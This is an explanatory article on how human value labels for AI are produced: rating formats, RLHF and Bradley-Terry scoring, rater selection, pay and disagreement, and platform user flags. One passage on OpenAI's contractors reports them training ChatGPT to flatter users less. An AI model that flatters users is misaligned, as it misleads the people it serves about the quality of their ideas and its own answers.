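# Human annotation of values: paid raters, user flags, and the problems of noise, bias and shifting label meaning

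## What is a value label, and how does it reach an AI system?

Human annotation of values means asking people to judge text, images or an AI system's answers, and storing their judgments in a form that a computer program can learn from. A value label is one stored judgment that something is harmful, acceptable, fair, helpful or preferable. AI developers use value labels to train a model towards answers people approve of, and to test whether the training worked. Many of the labels come from paid raters, whom research papers also call annotators, labellers or crowdworkers. Others come from ordinary users who report or rate what they see.

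Labelling values is one kind of data annotation. *Data Annotation as Measurement* (Harvey, Koenecke and Kizilcec, 2026) divides annotation into labelling (such as naming the species of a plant in a photograph), evaluation (scoring an essay, or picking the better of two AI answers) and production (writing a caption for a video). Value labels fall under labelling and evaluation. Harvey and her co-authors argue that annotation is a kind of measurement, in which a team defines a concept, builds an instrument for it, applies the instrument, and should then check whether the results are repeatable and correct. With values, the definition is already difficult because people disagree about what counts as harm.

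### One answer, four kinds of label

Suppose a parent asks a chatbot how to discipline a six-year-old who keeps hitting his brother. The chatbot advises taking the boy out of the room, explaining the rule once he is calm, and cancelling television for the day. It adds that a light smack on the hand sometimes works when nothing else does.

A rater can put this answer in a category, harmful or not harmful. OpenAI collected such labels for InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) asked contractors yes/no questions about each output, including whether it gives harmful advice and whether it expresses a moral judgment. A category is quick to record, but the label "harmful" would cover both the remark about a light smack and instructions for a beating.

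A score preserves that difference. Li, Mire and colleagues (2026), in *PluriHarms*, asked 100 people to rate the harmfulness of 150 prompts from 0 to 100. The researchers gave an example for each end of the scale, a question about today's weather in Seattle at 0 and a request for help with trafficking children at 100, and told people to place everything else in between by their own values. The prompts were users' requests, but the same scale works for a chatbot's answer. One rater might give the discipline answer a 35, but another rater's 35 would not necessarily mean the same thing.

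In a preference comparison, the rater sees two answers, perhaps this one and a version without the smack, and picks the better one. The rater doesn't have to decide what a score of 35 means, but the record no longer shows whether either answer was acceptable.

The parent may also press a thumbs-down button, which produces a user flag. Anthropic's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026) for its model Claude Opus 5 lists, among the data that may go into training, chats that users report through thumbs and feedback buttons. A thumbs-down alone doesn't show whether the parent objected to the smack, the tone or the length.

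Judging an item is a different task from identifying which values a text appeals to. Someone might note that the discipline answer appeals to parental authority and to the brother's safety, and still think the advice either harmful or harmless. *Will Annotators Disagree?* (Homayounirad, Liscio and colleagues, 2025) studies the descriptive task of identifying the human values that motivate an argument, and finds plenty of room for disagreement there too. Li and colleagues separated the two tasks by having a language model tag each prompt with the values, rights and duties it touched on, and asking the human participants only for harm ratings.

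### From the judgment to the model

Someone first has to choose the items to be labelled. Ouyang and colleagues took most of their prompts from customers who were trying out earlier versions of InstructGPT. They removed near-duplicates, allowed at most 200 prompts per customer, and put no customer's prompts in both the training and test sets. Li and colleagues wanted items that raters would disagree about, so they had a language model write 62,612 variants of risky prompts at eleven levels of harm. A search algorithm then picked 150, with a target of 64 per cent from the three middle levels. The discipline question is the sort of borderline item they were looking for, and it might appear once or never in a sample of ordinary customer traffic.

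The next step is the guidelines, the written instructions that define each label for raters. Ouyang and colleagues at first asked raters whether an output was "potentially harmful". They dropped the question because raters had to speculate too much about how somebody would use the output, and replaced it with narrower ones, such as whether the output contains violent content or denigrates a protected class. They also asked raters to put helpfulness first when labeling training data, but truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final test. The same rater could therefore follow the instructions correctly both times, yet prefer the smacking answer in a training comparison and reject it in the same comparison in the test.

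About 40 contractors labelled data for InstructGPT, after a screening that partly tested how well they spotted potentially harmful outputs. To speed up labelling, each contractor ranked four to nine answers to a prompt at once. A ranking of four answers contains six pairwise comparisons, and a ranking of nine contains 36.

When several raters judge the same item, the team usually wants a single result. If the raters sorted items into categories, the team often keeps the majority's choice, called the aggregated label. If three of five raters mark the discipline answer as harmful, it enters the training data as harmful, with no record of the two who disagreed. Comparisons don't need a vote, because a training program can use each one as a separate data point and fit scores to the whole set.

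Developers then train a model on the labels. Category labels usually produce a classifier, which estimates how likely a new text is to be harmful. Preference comparisons produce a reward model, which takes a prompt and an answer and returns a single number. Training adjusts it so that the answers raters preferred tend to score higher. The reward model then replaces the raters. In the last stage of the InstructGPT work, the language model answered prompts from a set of about 31,000 without human labels. The reward model scored the answers, and an algorithm adjusted the language model to produce higher-scoring ones, with a penalty for moving too far from its starting point. Researchers call this whole procedure reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. Through it, a few people's judgments about smacking can affect thousands of answers that no rater reads.

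Finally, the team tests the result against held-out labels, which were not used in training. Ouyang and colleagues split their raters into five groups, trained reward models on four groups and tested them on the fifth. The models correctly predicted 72.4 per cent of the choices made by raters in the training groups and 69.6 per cent of those made by the left-out group, so they had learned more than the quirks of individual raters. But all five groups came from one hired team, so the small drop is not evidence about parents in general. Ouyang and colleagues describe their procedure as fitting the model to the stated preferences of their labellers and researchers, rather than to any broader notion of human values.

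### How comparisons become scores

The step from choices to numbers rests on the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952 and is familiar from the ranking of competitors in sport, as *Efficient Bayesian Inference from Noisy Pairwise Comparisons* (2025) recounts. Each answer has a score, r. The probability that a rater prefers answer A to answer B is

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(rA − rB)))

Suppose A, the version of the discipline answer without the smack, has a score of 1.5, and B, the original, has a score of 0.5. The difference is 1, exp(−1) is about 0.37, and A wins with probability 1/1.37, or 73 per cent. A difference of 2 would give 88 per cent, and a difference of 0 an even chance. Scores of 101.5 and 100.5 would also give 73 per cent. Because only the difference matters, the scale has to be fixed by convention. *Alternative Strategies for Active Learning with Bayesian Bradley Terry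 Model* (2026), for instance, makes all the scores sum to zero. For the same reason, a high score doesn't show that an answer is acceptable, since it may just be the better of two bad ones.

Training uses the same formula to work out the scores from observed choices. For every comparison, the program computes a penalty equal to the negative logarithm of the probability it had assigned to the rater's actual choice. In the example, the penalty is 0.31 if the rater picks A and 1.31 if the rater picks B. The program adjusts the scores to minimize the total penalty. If 73 out of 100 raters pick A, the difference between the two scores ends up at about 1.

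*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists the assumptions behind this approach and adds that real preferences often violate them. One assumption is that preferences never run in a circle. Yet a rater might prefer a gentle answer to a strict one because it is kinder, the strict one to a long one because it is clearer, and the long one to the gentle one because it explains more. No three numbers, one for each answer, can reproduce that pattern. The approach also assumes that a single number can capture everything that matters about an answer, and that it makes no difference who judges it.

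That last assumption causes the most trouble for value labels. The formula treats every choice as if it came from one judge who wavers. The 73 per cent could come from 100 raters who would each pick the smack-free answer about three times in four, or from 73 who would always reject advice to smack and 27 who would always accept it. The fitted scores would be identical. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) reports a result by Qin and colleagues that recovering such hidden groups requires rankings of three or more answers, not just pairwise choices. Ouyang and colleagues had collected such rankings, but split them into pairs for training. Some newer methods drop the assumption that raters are alike. The one in *Efficient Bayesian Inference from Noisy Pairwise Comparisons* estimates a separate quality for each rater.

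An OpenAI experiment suggests that a single score per answer predicts a crowd's average preferences better than an individual's, although its scores came from written criteria rather than comparisons. In *CoVal*, Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues (2026) asked about 1,000 people from 19 countries what a good answer to a contested question should do or avoid, and computed a score for each answer from their ratings. In a follow-up study, individual raters preferred the higher-scoring of two answers a little over 60 per cent of the time, against 50 per cent by chance. Their choices were more predictable when the gap in scores was larger, as the Bradley-Terry curve predicts. The same scores correctly ordered about three in four pairs when checked against the averaged ranking of the whole crowd.

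### No answer key

A factual label can usually be checked later. If two raters disagree about whether the chatbot stated the local law on smacking correctly, a lawyer can look it up. But no later observation can settle whether the answer was harmful. Even if a researcher followed the family for ten years and learned what became of the boy, the raters could still disagree about whether a smack he had long forgotten was a harm, and about whether a chatbot should leave that choice to parents. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) makes the same distinction between preference data and the labels in a mathematical dataset, noting that people make preference judgments under particular instructions, in a particular culture and often in a hurry, and that two reasonable raters may disagree.

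Some value labels are still plainly wrong. A rater who marks the discipline answer as sexual content has made a mistake, whatever their values. Similarly, in an example from Harvey and colleagues, one can reject the label "strawberry" for a photograph of a tree without knowing the species. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, think the ordinary treatment of labels is reasonable where raters share an understanding of the question, already hold a stable view, and answer through an interface that does not distort it. They expect many comparisons with one clearly better answer to meet these conditions. The smacking answer is much less likely to meet them. Without an answer key, teams often rely on agreement, which is how often different raters give the same label, but Harvey and colleagues point out that raters can agree because they have all misread the guidelines in the same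 way.

Labels can fall short in several ways, and the remedies differ:

- Noise is unwanted variation in labels, between raters or within one rater. The same person scores the discipline answer 30 on Monday and 55 on Thursday.
- Bias is error that leans in one direction and so does not average out with more labels. Raters in a hurry read the sensible opening, miss the line about smacking, and all give harm scores that are too low.
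- Coverage is how well the people, cases, languages and options in the data represent those the system will meet. Raters judged the answer in English and for a six-year-old, and the chatbot goes on to advise the parents of a teenager in Korean.
- Label drift is a change over time in what a label means or in where raters draw its boundary. The discipline answer passes as acceptable one year and counts as harmful the next, though not a word of it has changed.

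Collecting more labels of the same kind reduces only the noise. If individual scores have a standard deviation of 20 points, the average of 25 independent raters has a standard deviation of 4, but a bias of 10 points stays at 10 however many raters are added. Calling labels biased also assumes that there is a correct answer from which they depart. The hurried raters did depart from it, since they had not read what they were judging. It is much less clear that raters who see nothing wrong with a light smack are in error.

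### What people still judge in 2026

Training now also relies on signals other than human comparisons. In mathematics and coding, a program can often check an answer against a known solution, and the result serves as the reward. For open-ended tasks, *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) describes the recent shift to rubrics, which are lists of explicit criteria that a language model applies to each answer. AI judges are also used in testing. Anthropic (2026) measures political even-handedness by giving a Claude model 1,350 pairs of requests from opposite political sides and having another Claude model grade the answers.

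The discipline question has no known answer to check against. *JudgmentBench* (2026) names preference comparisons and rubrics as the two dominant forms of supervision for such tasks, and companies still pay people to make the comparisons. Anthropic wrote in its September 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 that it engages workers for preference selection, safety evaluation and adversarial testing (trying to provoke bad behaviour). Google's *Public Summary of Training Content for General-Purpose AI models* (2026) lists human-preference data for the Gemini 3 Pro family. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) mentions data created by the company, its vendors and experienced professionals, but does not separate judgments from other work.

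People also judge the rules that AI judges apply. In August 2025 OpenAI reported that it had gathered views from more than 1,000 people on how its models should behave. It had changed parts of its Model Spec, the document that sets out the intended behaviour, while deferring some proposals and setting others aside. The participants in Hitzig and colleagues' study rated each criterion from −10 (avoid this) to 10 (do this) and could add their own. Someone who writes "never recommend hitting a child" has made a value label too. If an AI judge applies that criterion to every answer about discipline, a badly worded or one-sided version can do far more damage than one careless comparison. Some rubrics are generated automatically from reference answers, and according to *JudgmentBench*, much of the research assumes that these are about as informative as rubrics written by experts. None of the three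 training summaries from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI gives a figure for how much of a model's reward still comes from human judgment.

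## Who are the paid raters, and how are they chosen?

AI companies find paid raters in several main ways. On crowdwork platforms such as Amazon Mechanical Turk (MTurk), a company posts small tasks at a fixed price, and anyone who meets its conditions can take them. Outsourcing firms employ raters and sell their work in bulk. TIME reported that dozens of workers in Kenya at one such firm, Sama, spent months reading and classifying hate speech, violence and descriptions of sexual abuse for OpenAI, for less than $2 an hour. Survey panels such as Prolific record their members' age, sex and country in advance, so researchers can invite a sample with the mix of people they want.

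The fourth route, the expert marketplace, recruits people for their occupation or degree and has grown since 2025. Business Insider (2026) obtained a 439-row spreadsheet of jobs from a project that one such company, Handshake, ran for OpenAI. The jobs included commercial pilot, composer and soil scientist. Cox (2026) reports in *People Training OpenAI’s AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI* that another company, Mercor, hires contractors who review ChatGPT material. According to an internal document Cox obtained, more than ten thousand contractors work on some OpenAI projects.

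A soil scientist is well suited to check an answer about soil, but expertise covers only part of the judgment behind a value label. A child psychologist knows what research has found about smacking, but whether a chatbot should suggest it also depends on how much should be left to parents, which a psychology degree doesn't settle.

### The InstructGPT screening test

OpenAI's selection of raters for InstructGPT is history by now, but Ouyang and colleagues published the procedure step by step. The candidates came from Upwork, a site for hiring freelancers, and from Scale AI, a company that supplies labelled data. The researchers assessed them in four ways:

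1. Candidates marked which prompts and answers in a set were sensitive, meaning likely to provoke strong negative feelings. The researchers had labelled the same set and measured how often each candidate agreed with them.
2. Candidates ranked several answers to the same prompt by overall quality, and the researchers again measured agreement with their own labels.
3. Candidates wrote answers to a few sensitive prompts that called for nuance. The researchers rated each answer from 1 to 7.
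4. Candidates said for which topics or cultural groups they felt comfortable identifying sensitive speech.

The researchers looked for about 75 per cent agreement on the first two tests and an average of about 6 out of 7 on the third. The fourth criterion has no objective score, so they made the final choice by their own judgment, using anonymised results. They had added this criterion because they wanted a team of raters that could recognise offence to many different groups, but for legal reasons they could not hire by demographic criteria.

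Suppose the first set had included the discipline answer, with its remark about a light smack, and the researchers had marked it as sensitive. A candidate who thought it wouldn't upset anyone would have lost a point, whether they had read it carelessly or held a different view of smacking.

Of the roughly 40 people on the team, 19 answered a voluntary survey about themselves. Filipinos and Bangladeshis made up 22 per cent each and Americans 17 per cent. About three quarters were under 35, nobody was over 64, and almost nine in ten had a university degree. These figures are only rough, because each person accounts for about five points and half the team didn't reply. Ouyang and colleagues write that the group clearly does not represent everyone who will use the models or be affected by them.

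### A lighter test and a wider search

Anthropic chose its raters differently in the same year. Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022), in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, guessed that people who write well and have interesting conversations with an AI also judge its answers better, so they spot-checked workers' writing instead of testing their labels. They invited US-based MTurk workers with "master" status, which Amazon grants for a good record, to chat with the models and choose between two answers at each turn. About 20 people were producing some 80 per cent of the data. The researchers assessed those 20 by the sophistication and variety of their dialogues, and drew up a list of workers to keep. They largely let the workers decide for themselves what "helpful" and "harmful" meant, hoping that a varied crowd would make up for the lighter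 checking.

Bai and colleagues later compared the workers' choices with those of Anthropic's researchers and found that they agreed about 63 per cent of the time, where guessing would give 50 per cent. They call this poor compared with OpenAI's result. They had also tried MTurk's general and international workers and thought the quality considerably lower, though they relied on spot checks, not a systematic study. Checking workers' writing favours those fluent in written English, and may exclude people who write poor English but judge harm well.

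For *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, Kirk and colleagues (2024) chose participants for their backgrounds, recruiting 1,500 people from 75 countries through Prolific, including samples from the United Kingdom and the United States that matched the census. Participants described their backgrounds and preferences, then talked to language models and rated the answers. This gives far wider coverage than a team of 40, at least among people who join online panels. But each conversation had a single participant, so no two people rated the same item. The data can show that people in different countries prefer different things in their own conversations, but not how they would have judged the same answer about smacking.

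### How selection produces agreement

*RLHF Deciphered* (2024), a critical survey of reinforcement learning from human feedback, describes agreement with experts as a standard criterion for deciding which raters to keep. If a team selects raters this way and later reports high agreement as a sign of good labels, that agreement is partly a result of the selection, which turned away many of the people who would have disagreed.

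Suppose 100 people apply for a rating job and take a test in which they label 20 answers about raising children. Fourteen are clear cases that every careful applicant labels the same way. The other six recommend a light smack. The researchers and 60 of the applicants call all six harmful, while the other 40 applicants call them acceptable. Those 40 therefore match the researchers on only 14 of the 20 answers, or 70 per cent, and fail a cutoff of 75 per cent, while the other 60 match on all 20.

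Before the test, two applicants picked at random would have agreed about a smacking answer 52 per cent of the time (0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4). The people hired agree 100 per cent of the time, because the test selected applicants who already held the same view. The test also screens out careless applicants as intended, since someone who clicked at random would match on about 10 of the 20 answers and fail. But it rejects lenient applicants too, and the hiring team never finds out how many of each it rejected.

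Ouyang and colleagues hired a second group of raters from the same vendors without giving them the screening test. These raters agreed with each other 77.3 per cent of the time, compared with 72.6 per cent for the screened raters, so screening did not visibly inflate overall agreement in that project. It could still have narrowed the range of views on sensitive items. Most of the prompts were ordinary requests for text or ideas, so an effect confined to a few contested answers would hardly show in the average.

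The 75 per cent cutoff was demanding. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), an earlier OpenAI project in which people compared summaries of texts, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues reported that the researchers agreed with each other only 73 per cent of the time, and that leaving out workers with poorer agreement did not help. If the InstructGPT researchers agreed no more often about its varied prompts, a typical researcher could have narrowly failed a ranking test scored against a colleague's rankings.

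Selection also affects what a final test can prove. Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues, in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), called it "perilous" to evaluate a model with the same people whose labels trained it. A good result shows that the model has learned to please those people, but not that their judgments capture what matters. The unscreened group partly addressed this problem. Its members preferred InstructGPT to the older GPT-3 about as often as the training raters did, so the result did not depend on the screening test, though it could still depend on who signs up with Upwork and Scale AI.

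### What OpenAI's contractors read in 2026

In *Inside ‘Project Lily’*, an article for the technology news site 404 Media, Cox (2026) reports that OpenAI has hundreds of contractors reading real ChatGPT conversations. The article draws on internal documents and an interview with someone who works with the prompts. The contractors choose a task from a dashboard, read the user's prompt, which may include a whole conversation, and summarise what they think the user wants. They then rate and criticise a set of answers that ChatGPT has generated.

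According to one guide for raters, an excellent answer shows an understanding of the user's intent, gives accurate help and has a style that is "clear, natural and appropriately warm". Other documents show contractors training ChatGPT to flatter users less and to avoid presenting itself as human. The guides also tell raters to pass on tasks that raise possible safety concerns or contain personal information.

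With the discipline question, a contractor would have to settle the second stage before the ratings made sense. One might write that the parent wants the hitting to stop, and another that the parent wants permission to smack. The first could then rate an answer highly and the second rate the same answer poorly, even if they held the same values. Ouyang and colleagues had already warned that raters can mistake a user's intention because they see only the prompt. Project Lily's contractors sometimes also see a summary of what the user has asked before, which in some cases includes where the person may live. That can help them judge what "appropriately warm" means for this parent, but it lets a stranger learn more about the family. The dashboard shows no usernames, and OpenAI filters personal details out of the conversations, though it acknowledges that some get through.

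Cox found that other contractors check the raters' work, partly to catch raters who let an AI do it for them. Constantin (2026) reports in *Hundreds of contractors are reportedly reading real ChatGPT conversations* that Anthropic also has people review conversations if the user has switched on the relevant setting.

### Pay, time and training

In September 2025 the Alphabet Workers Union, part of the Communications Workers of America (AWU-CWA), and the advocacy group TechEquity published *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, a study of American data workers. The team tested a questionnaire on union members, posted it on social media and shared it through workers' networks. It received 160 responses and interviewed 15 of the respondents. The sample was not random, and people with complaints are more likely to answer such a call. The publishers also campaign for better conditions. Respondents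 also included content writers and people who rate search results. The study's percentages therefore can't be generalized to all raters.

Respondents earned a median of $15 an hour and were paid for a median of 29 hours a week. Two thirds spent at least three hours a week waiting at the computer for tasks, and only 30 per cent of respondents were paid for that time. Fifty-three per cent said they were not paid for taking the tests that qualify them for jobs. A company that doesn't pay for its tests tends to get people who can afford to take them or who are desperate enough for work.

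Of the respondents, 69 per cent had to meet an average estimated time for each task, and more than half of those thought it was often too short for accurate work. One worker described having five minutes to decide whether a YouTube video broke the rules, even though the video could last three hours. More than 60 per cent of respondents at least occasionally skipped a task or passed it on for lack of time, and 33 per cent did so frequently every week. If workers skip mostly long and difficult items, the items that most need careful judgment will have the fewest labels.

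Training and feedback were often poor too. At least once a month, 83 per cent received tasks they had not been adequately trained for. Only 14 per cent found the standards for staying in good standing completely clear. A former worker for the platform Outlier said the projects were subjective, "but they like to say it is objective". Someone with a doctorate described a recruitment drive for biology experts who, apart from one task, did the same work as everyone else. The term "expert rater" can therefore describe how people were hired rather than the work they do.

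Evidence from outside the union also points to time pressure. The Guardian interviewed ten current and former employees of GlobalLogic, which supplies raters for Google's Gemini. One described the strain of completing dozens of tasks a day, each within ten minutes, in a passage quoted in Casilli's *The Guardian Did the Right Thing (and I’m Even Mentioned in It)*. Other raters were more positive. A freelancer who rated chats for Outlier told Nieman Lab that most projects paid $17 to $20 an hour and that the income was "incredibly helpful". In the InstructGPT survey, 17 of the 19 respondents agreed that their pay was fair. Their conditions were very different from those of raters on a five-minute timer, since they belonged to a small team whose members could ask the researchers questions in a shared chat room.

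### Would other raters have given other labels?

In August 2026, *Whose Gold?* (Jha, 2026) tested whether different pools of raters are interchangeable, using two existing datasets in which different pools had judged the same answers. MultiPref contains 10,461 comparisons between answers from six models, each judged by two crowdworkers and two screened experts. In MT-Bench, a test of chatbots, the benchmark's authors and the experts they recruited had judged some of the same pairs of answers.

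The two experts on each MultiPref item disagreed 50.1 per cent of the time, so they often had no majority verdict. Jha's main analysis keeps only the items on which each pool was unanimous, and compares the two pools' verdicts (first answer better, second answer better, or a tie).

| Dataset | Pools compared | Items | Different label | Opposite winner | Models that changed rank |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
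| MultiPref | Experts and crowdworkers | 2,885 | 23.6% | 9.2% | 0 of 6 |
| MT-Bench | Authors and recruited experts | 246 | 30.5% | 8.5% | 0 of 6 |

Hiring the other pool would have reversed the winner on roughly one MultiPref item in eleven. Jha calls this 9.2 per cent a floor because it covers only unanimous items, which are probably easier. Over all 10,461 comparisons, the figure ranges from 2.5 to 29.8 per cent, depending on how split pairs are counted. Counting every split as a tie gives the low figure, because a pool that records a tie has no winner to reverse. Two pairs of crowdworkers would sometimes reach opposite verdicts too, and Jha doesn't measure how often, so expertise may account for only part of the 9.2 per cent.

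The stability in the last column reflects averaging and some luck. Suppose two models meet in 1,000 comparisons and a change of pool reverses 92 of them. If 46 go one way and 46 the other, neither model's share of wins changes. In MultiPref the reversals did not cancel exactly, and the change of pool moved the models' win rates by between −2.1 and +2.8 percentage points. Shifts of that size alter a ranking only when two models have similar win rates. Jha estimates that any two models less than about 4.3 points apart have at least a 5 per cent chance of changing places. Of the five gaps between neighbours in the MultiPref ranking, one was 11.1 points and the other four ranged from 0.8 to 2.9 points. The closest pair had a 38 per cent chance of changing places but did not.

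When Jha redrew the items at random many times, the two pools' rankings differed in 28 per cent of the draws. With ten models spread over the same range of win rates, the estimated chance that at least one changes place is 86 per cent, and with twenty a change is almost certain. These estimates assume that the shifts are independent and follow a bell curve, which is hard to confirm with only six models. Still, given these estimates, a stable ranking is not safe evidence that the individual labels are reliable.

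A reward model learns from individual comparisons, so reversals scattered evenly across topics would mostly add noise to its training. If they cluster on one kind of answer, such as advice on discipline, the model will learn one pool's view of it. Jha suspects that reward models inherit the difference between pools but did not train any to test this. The three AI judges in the study all agreed more often with the crowdworkers than with the experts, by 3.7 to 6.9 percentage points. How well an AI judge appears to match human judgment therefore depends partly on whom the developer hired. Jha recommends naming the pool alongside any agreement figure and keeping each rater's labels.

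### The case against treating raters as interchangeable

In *The Consensus Trap*, a review of 346 papers, Munir, Kapania and colleagues (2026) object to the usual way of choosing raters. They say projects select people for past accuracy, speed and low disagreement with others, treating workers as interchangeable. This ignores knowledge that comes from living in a community, such as knowing when a post is a threat. They add that platforms can reject work that departs from the instructions and withhold payment for it, so raters learn to give the answer the customer expects. Some of the consensus among raters therefore comes from the pay rules, in addition to any that comes from how they were selected.

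Practical constraints explain much of what the critics dislike. Ouyang and colleagues kept their team small so that they could talk to its members often, and they collected only one label for most comparisons to save money. There are also the legal limits on hiring by demographics, and every project needs some protection against bad work. One contractor told Cox about choosing answers at random, or deliberately picking the worst to sabotage the models' training. A company that dropped all selection would collect many such labels.

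That is a good reason to test raters, but not to require them to share the researchers' views on contested questions. In the example with 100 applicants, the team could score only the fourteen clear answers. The 40 lenient applicants would pass, while someone clicking at random would still get only about seven right. The six smacking answers could stay in the test unscored, as a record of how far the applicants differ. If only the researchers decide which cases are clear, their choice of questions will still reflect their views. Giving the draft test to a few dozen people from outside the team would cheaply show where they disagree.

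## What do user flags and ratings measure?

The people who flag posts or rate a chatbot's answers are those who happened to see the item, felt strongly enough to respond and found the button. Nobody recruits or screens them, or pays them to judge items they would rather skip, so flags and ratings can come from a far wider range of people than a hired team of 40. But the number of flags on a post depends on how many people saw it and how readily they complain, as well as on how bad it is.

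### From the button to the decision

Suppose the parent copies the chatbot's advice, including the light smack, into a public post on a social media platform. A viewer who objects can flag the post by picking a reason from a menu. *Incorporating Procedural Fairness in Flag Submissions on Social Media Platforms* (Shim and Jhaver, 2024) describes a single step with 14 categories on Reddit and a process with several steps on X. Some platforms also show their rules during flagging or offer a text box.

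The report then joins a queue, and the category the user chose can affect its position. According to *What is a flag for?* (Crawford and Gillespie, 2014), reports of sexual content involving children went straight to review on YouTube in 2014, and reports of graphic nudity might go ahead of reports of drug abuse. On most sites, a reviewer employed by the platform or by a contractor removed the post, left it up, or passed a doubtful case to the company's policy team. Software can do some of the sorting and deciding.

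After the review, the platform has two value labels for the same post and can use either to train a classifier. The viewer's flag records that somebody objected, while the reviewer's decision records whether the post broke the platform's rules. If the rules don't cover advice about smacking, the flag marks the post as objectionable and the decision marks it as acceptable. A classifier trained only on reviewed flags also never learns from posts that viewers didn't report.

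In the European Union, Article 16 of the Digital Services Act (DSA) requires online platforms to let anyone report content they consider illegal, which is a different complaint from saying that it breaks the platform's rules. For *It is unfair, and it would be unwise to expect the user* (2025), Sekwenz, Wagner and Parkin interviewed 12 regulators and professional reporters of illegal content, and took them through the reporting screens of Facebook and TikTok. The experts thought the extra options gave users more power but also required them to understand the law. Someone who dislikes the smacking post would have to decide whether it is unlawful, against the rules, or neither.

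### A narrow vocabulary of complaint

Crawford and Gillespie argue that flags offer only a "narrow vocabulary of complaint". A flag records that someone objected, but hardly anything about why or how strongly. The database entry is the same whether the viewer who flagged the smacking post found it mildly irritating or was beaten as a child and was badly shaken by it.

Longer menus help, but they still limit what users can report. YouTube had the most elaborate menu in 2014, with submenus, a field for the time at which the offending material appeared and 500 characters for details. But users still had to fit their complaints into YouTube's categories, and there was no scale for how serious they were. On Flickr, a photo-sharing site, users could report that a photo had the wrong rating, but not that it should be removed. Users also had no way to flag a post as troubling but worth keeping, although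 YouTube itself made that judgment about the video of Neda, a woman shot during the 2009 protests in Iran. It decided that the video broke its rules on violence but left it up as newsworthy.

The reason recorded for a flag may also differ from the user's real reason. Several Facebook users flagged a still of two men kissing in the soap opera *EastEnders* as graphic sexual content. Facebook removed it, then restored it and apologised after a public outcry. If the users objected only because both people were men, their choice from the flagging menu could not show that.

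Crawford and Gillespie suspect that this vagueness suits the companies. A platform can cite flags as the community's wish when it removes a post, or dismiss the same flags as a prank or a campaign when it keeps the post up. The essay supports this with well-chosen cases rather than a count of decisions, so it shows that companies can do this but not how often they do.

Interviews with people who flag posts suggest that the categories measure even less than their names imply. For *Cleaning Up the Streets*, Zhang, Montague and Jhaver (2023) interviewed 25 social media users, most of them from marginalised groups, who had recently flagged something. All relied on their own sense of right and wrong, and few had consulted the platform's rules. They first decided that a post should be removed and then looked for the closest category. One was unsure how platforms distinguish teasing from harassment.

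Some flags didn't reflect the flagger's own judgment. One man said he might flag a post without checking it if someone asked him to. He also sometimes "liked" offensive posts, hoping they would spread, attract more flags and be reviewed sooner. A program that treated his likes as approval would have learned the opposite of what he meant.

Missing flags are just as hard to interpret. One woman thought a post calling a sexual assault victim a liar should come down, but didn't flag it because she expected Twitter to treat it as opinion. Others had seen platforms ignore their reports and now flagged selectively. The sample is small and contains only people who flag, so it can't show how common any of this is or why other people don't flag.

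A text box would let people explain why they flagged a post. Shim and Jhaver randomly assigned 2,936 Americans to flag posts through one of 54 designs. A text box made people feel more able to express their objection, and seeing the rules made the process seem more transparent. These results concern how fair the process felt and don't establish that the flags became more accurate.

### Counting flags

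The number of flags an item can expect is

expected flags = views × p

where p is the probability that a viewer who sees the item flags it. Suppose two posts are equally harmful, and 0.1 per cent of viewers flag either one. The first has 100,000 views and collects about 100 flags. The second has 1,000 views and collects about one. Reviewers who work through the most-flagged posts first will reach the popular post long before the other. The less popular post also has a 37 per cent chance (0.999 to the power of 1,000) of getting no flag at all. If the platform uses unflagged posts as examples of acceptable content, it may then teach a classifier that this one is fine.

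Dividing flags by views corrects for audience size and gives both posts an expected rate of 0.1 per cent. But the estimate for the small post is very rough. With one flag in 1,000 views, the 95 per cent confidence interval for the true rate runs from about 0.003 to 0.56 per cent. The platform would still need somebody to look at the small post.

A second problem remains even with millions of views, because p is itself a product:

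p = P(viewer objects) × P(viewer flags, given that they object)

A platform can't tell from the flag rate alone whether a post is widely disliked or offends a few determined people. If 10 per cent of viewers object to a post and one in a hundred of those reports it, the flag rate is 0.1 per cent. The rate is the same if only 0.1 per cent object but all of them report it. A confusing reporting form lowers the share of objectors who report. In October 2025 the European Commission preliminarily found that Facebook and Instagram had failed to provide a simple way to report illegal content, according to EU Reporter's *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok and Meta in breach of their transparency obligations* (2025).

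Viewers aren't a random sample of the public either, because recommendation software and friendships determine who sees a post. If the smacking post circulates mainly among parents who smack, it may reach 100,000 people and get almost no flags.

A hostile group can distort both the number of flags and the flag rate. Suppose a gay couple post a lawful video about raising their son, and 1,000 ordinary viewers see it without complaint. Then 150 people who want such videos off the site open it and flag it. The video now has more flags than the harmful post with 100,000 views. Dividing flags by views makes the distortion worse, because 150 flags from 1,150 views is a rate of 13 per cent, or 130 times that of the harmful posts.

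### What reports on Yahoo Answers caught

The best large test of flags against human review comes from Yahoo Answers, a now-defunct website where users answered each other's questions. Its inspectors checked each reported post before deciding whether to delete it. *The Social World of Content Abusers in Community Question Answering* (Kayes, Kourtellis and colleagues, 2015) analysed 10 million of these reports from 2012 and 2013. Users could file as many reports as they liked and faced no penalty for false ones.

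The number of reports a user filed correlated strongly with the number that inspectors upheld, at 0.80 for questions and 0.92 for answers. Kayes and colleagues conclude that a reported post very likely did break the rules, and that users in general weren't abusing the system. The correlation only partly supports this. It would be 1 even if inspectors upheld exactly half of each user's reports, so a high value doesn't show what share of reports were valid. But it is evidence against there being a large group of users who filed reports in bulk and were nearly always wrong.

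Flags were much less useful for deciding which people to remove. Among the 1 per cent of users with the most flags, only about half had lost their accounts. Some of the others were simply very active, and had collected many flags because they had posted a great deal. The researchers therefore fitted a straight line that predicted valid flags from the number of posts, and scored each user by the difference:

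deviance = valid flags received − (a + b × posts)

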